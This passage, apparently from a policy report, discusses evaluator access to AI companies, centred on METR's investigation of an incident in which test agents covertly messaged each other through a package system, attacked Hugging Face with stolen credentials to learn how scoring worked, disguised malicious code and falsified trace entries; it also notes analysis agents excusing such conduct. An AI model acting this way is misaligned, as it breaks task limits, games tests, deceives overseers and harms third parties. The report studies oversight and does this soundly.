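OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart during the test, but they left each other messages on an internal system that supplies software packages. METR calls the result a message board. OpenAI's copy contained about 20 million entries. The investigators received the 1.2 million that began with the two letters the agents used to mark their messages. They pieced these together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They also examined the other entries with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked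 like deliberate communication.

OpenAI also gave the investigators about 1,300 traces with the raw chain of thought. It attested that it had not redacted the traces, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction.

The messages showed that about 1,200 agents had used the board and how they divided up the work. The agents' chain of thought explained why about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal its answers.

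The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not question the internal research model that ran about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

These traces came from a test, so they contained no requests from customers like Ana, which probably made it much easier for OpenAI to share them in full. They may still have contained other people's secrets, because the agents had found working credentials and downloaded private datasets from Hugging Face.

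### How 285 traces became 1,300

For the first two visits, OpenAI selected about 285 traces by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This was a sensible way to find the attackers, but it could easily miss agents that had only planned or discussed the attack. The investigators questioned how OpenAI had built the set, and they described its gaps in a draft report.

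For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It searched the test's traces from 7 to 13 July for the location of the message board and found 1,196 traces that contained it. Some were already in the first set, so the two sets together contained about 1,300 different traces.

The larger set allowed the investigators to correct at least one mistake. They had seen the word "PHASEONE" in many messages and taken it for a stage of a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually given to an agent that had organised much of the others' work.

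To test how complete their set of traces was, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the traces for the step where an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages. Many traces had small gaps or ended early, so the set contained a little over 90% of what agents had done on the board.

The regulator in the invoice case would do the same when it picks e-mails from the mail server and looks for the traces behind them. But a sample of 100 is small. Even if every message in it had a match, the investigators could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of all messages lacked one. The test also could not detect messages sent by other routes. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the package system. METR's understanding was consistent with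 this estimate, but METR did not investigate carefully. Agents had also exchanged some files on outside services.

Agents had falsified entries in some traces, though METR found only small and obvious cases. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and METR could not rule out that agents had altered it by then. A copy made on 13 July would have reduced this uncertainty.

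The traces showed roughly when each run began and ended but not when each step took place. The investigators needed the step times to work out who had influenced whom, so they estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. In the invoice case, the regulator's copies give the time of each step only as seconds since its run began, which is enough because each run is independent of the others. If agents can communicate, the overseer needs timestamps from the same clock across all the traces.

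The investigators got the larger set of traces only because OpenAI invited them back. If they had not returned after the planned two days, they would have based their report on about a fifth of the traces, all chosen by OpenAI. An access agreement should therefore give investigators the right to return if their first dataset has gaps.

### Using AI to read the traces

Many of the traces were millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 traces would contain nearly a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time. The investigators therefore had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free credits, or roughly $300 per trace.

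OpenAI's safety filters initially interfered with the investigation because the material was about hacking, so OpenAI let the investigators use the model without the filters. It also raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. Without these changes, the investigators might not have finished, even with permission to read every trace.

The analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages and often made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing an early version of a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of traces.

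The analysis agents also tended to side with the agent they were reading about. In one trace, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the plan.

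GPT-5.6 Sol was a poor choice for an independent analysis of the traces because it had also run about 5% of the attacking agents. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had. The investigators could have run a downloadable model from another developer on OpenAI's premises, given it a sample of the traces, and compared its results with Sol's. That model would have had no part in the attack, though it might have been weaker.

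METR thinks that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI. The invoice case is much easier, because people can read all 120 redacted traces and use AI only to search them.

### What OpenAI allowed in the published report

OpenAI's right to redact non-public information limited how much of the agents' reasoning the investigators could publish. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how it had trained and used the internal model.

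The brackets show readers which words are the agent's own, but readers cannot check whether the paraphrases are fair. The limit of thirty seems stricter than necessary, since even 100 short passages are far too few to train a rival's model. OpenAI could have reviewed each passage for secrets instead of capping the number.

OpenAI also commented on parts of the report that it did not want to redact, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

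### Was it a good precedent?

METR calls the investigation "an excellent precedent" for independent work on misaligned agents, with good reason. OpenAI let outsiders in while its own investigation was still going on, showed them unredacted traces, and found more data when they complained about gaps.

Critics of voluntary evaluations doubt that evaluators invited in by a company can be independent. One reader commented on the summary of METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That applies to the August investigation too, given METR's worry about discouraging other companies.

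Critics say that terms like OpenAI's prevent real independence. Their case is much stronger about the questions investigators could address than about the evidence they could get. The investigators noticed that the first set of traces was too narrow and obtained a better one, but however good their evidence was, they could not report on OpenAI's safeguards, where the company had most to lose. A regulator should not accept a limit like that.

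### Three other arrangements in 2026

The *Frontier Risk Report* came from a pilot in which METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The most detailed terms below come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

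| | METR's pilot at four companies | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Each company's most capable internal models, with raw chain of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored AI | Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices, with its equipment and internal tools | Selected models and records for each assessor. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides |
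| User data | The pilot was about agents that the companies used internally | The October assessment was about Anthropic's own research | The traces offered come from training, tests and internal use |
| Redaction | Companies could remove anything non-public | In the October assessment, Anthropic could remove anything non-public | OpenAI can ask for cuts to confidential information |
| Publication | No company could block the report, but each could quit silently | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their own findings, but Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
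| Delay | Companies saw a draft one week before publication | METR published the October assessment on 5 November | OpenAI can ask for a delay |

None of these arrangements focused on customers' messages, so they are more useful for deciding who should control a report than for deciding how to protect someone like Ana.

### Silent exits and large redactions

METR's pilot looked at whether agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but not one that could withstand strong efforts to stop it.

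The companies had no right to approve the report, and METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. But a company could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone until it had approved the use of its private information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some supporting details were removed without any note. METR also left out a few unflattering claims because they were neither solid enough nor central to the assessment.

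Anthropic's October terms went further. The company compared METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside banks, although those examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot block the team's conclusions. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

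Two METR documents published within about two weeks of each other show that whether a company has a veto can be a poor guide to how much it will remove. Anthropic removed nothing from the earlier one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although older terms let it veto the whole review. It had no veto over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

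The difference probably comes from what each review covered. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from a risk report that Anthropic had already written, whereas the October assessment measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

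That table helps, but it cannot replace the evidence. METR says much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the August investigators, had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra argued that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control.

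This matters less in the invoice case. The regulator's main findings will be the number of errors and how they happened, and a company would struggle to show that either was a trade secret.

### OpenAI's narrower access

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. The November programme "appears much more restrictive", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting a separate commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers that claim plausible and welcomes the programme, but thinks it falls short of Altman's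 promise.

Transluce's six-week pilot starts in early December. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps internal, and read a large number of traces from past training and testing. They cannot publish results about internal-only models. Under that rule, METR could not have published most of its August findings, because about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal model.

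Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This restriction on publishing protects readers from rumours, but an employee's account of a mistake may stay private unless a record supports it.

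METR will study OpenAI's largest training run of its kind to date and can set its own priorities. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

The best term in these agreements may be that Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how that affected Transluce's conclusions. The regulator in the invoice case could do the same. If the company refused to produce the mail server's records, for example, readers would learn that the regulator had asked for them and could not check for missing traces without them.

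### Testing the terms against evaluators' conditions

On 18 September, more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Some signatories work for METR or Transluce, which stood to benefit from better terms. The conditions are still a useful test because they are specific.

**Independence.** The forum says evaluators should have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company. It would allow a fee that doesn't depend on their findings. Transluce, like METR in August, is taking no payment from OpenAI apart from computing and other practical support. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, but says pooled or government funding would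 be better.

Companies should use several evaluators with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree. OpenAI chose four. Anthropic also works with Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. The August investigation had researchers from two organisations, but they wrote a single report.

**Transparency.** The forum accepts redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only through a time-limited process. OpenAI in August and Anthropic in October had a much wider right, since they could remove any non-public information. METR's pilot also falls short because it allowed companies to leave silently. The forum wants evaluators to be able to speak directly to a company's board. Transluce comes close, since it can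 take complaints to an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings.

Evaluators need protection from lawsuits and loss of funding in retaliation for unflattering findings. They need it even when nobody makes a threat, as METR's caution about upsetting companies shows.

Evaluators should have the same access as the company's senior risk staff, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. That exception would cover Ana's trace. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to this standard, while Transluce's falls well short.

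Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly demands "employee-equivalent access." It argues that testing a finished model just before release is too late, because some of the worst risks can arise while a company uses the model internally. These risks also depend on how well the company monitors its agents. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument, since most of the agents ran a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

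By that standard, Apollo's own agreement with OpenAI is a compromise, because it covers only agreed models and records. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly how the agreement limits its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the pilot. That right seems a reasonable minimum when an evaluator cannot get full access, because it lets readers discount the findings accordingly.

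### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The forum also wants evaluators to have candid one-to-one conversations with staff. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over how they handled sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes both sides' accounts.

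OpenAI said an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information they had shared or with whom.

Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was the way he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged staff from speaking freely about safety.

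Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. OpenAI may have had a clear policy on secrets that barely covered how to treat an invited investigator. In that case, an employee could break the policy while honestly trying to help. The researchers may also have known the rule and ignored it, or OpenAI may have used the rule as a pretext.

Whichever is true, the dispute is likely to make other employees more careful about what they tell investigators. That would hurt investigations, because staff know things that aren't in the traces. In August, METR could judge what was missing from OpenAI's datasets because the company's researchers helped it understand how they had been put together.

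An access agreement should therefore include written rules for staff as well as for investigators. In the invoice case, the rules could let the company's engineers discuss how the agent, the database and the logging software work, and any trace the regulator has already opened, but forbid them to hand over customers' documents or live passwords. An engineer who was unsure could ask a named person at the independent organisation that keeps the access log, and get an answer within one working day. The company should promise in writing not to punish anyone who follows that answer, even if it turns out to be wrong.
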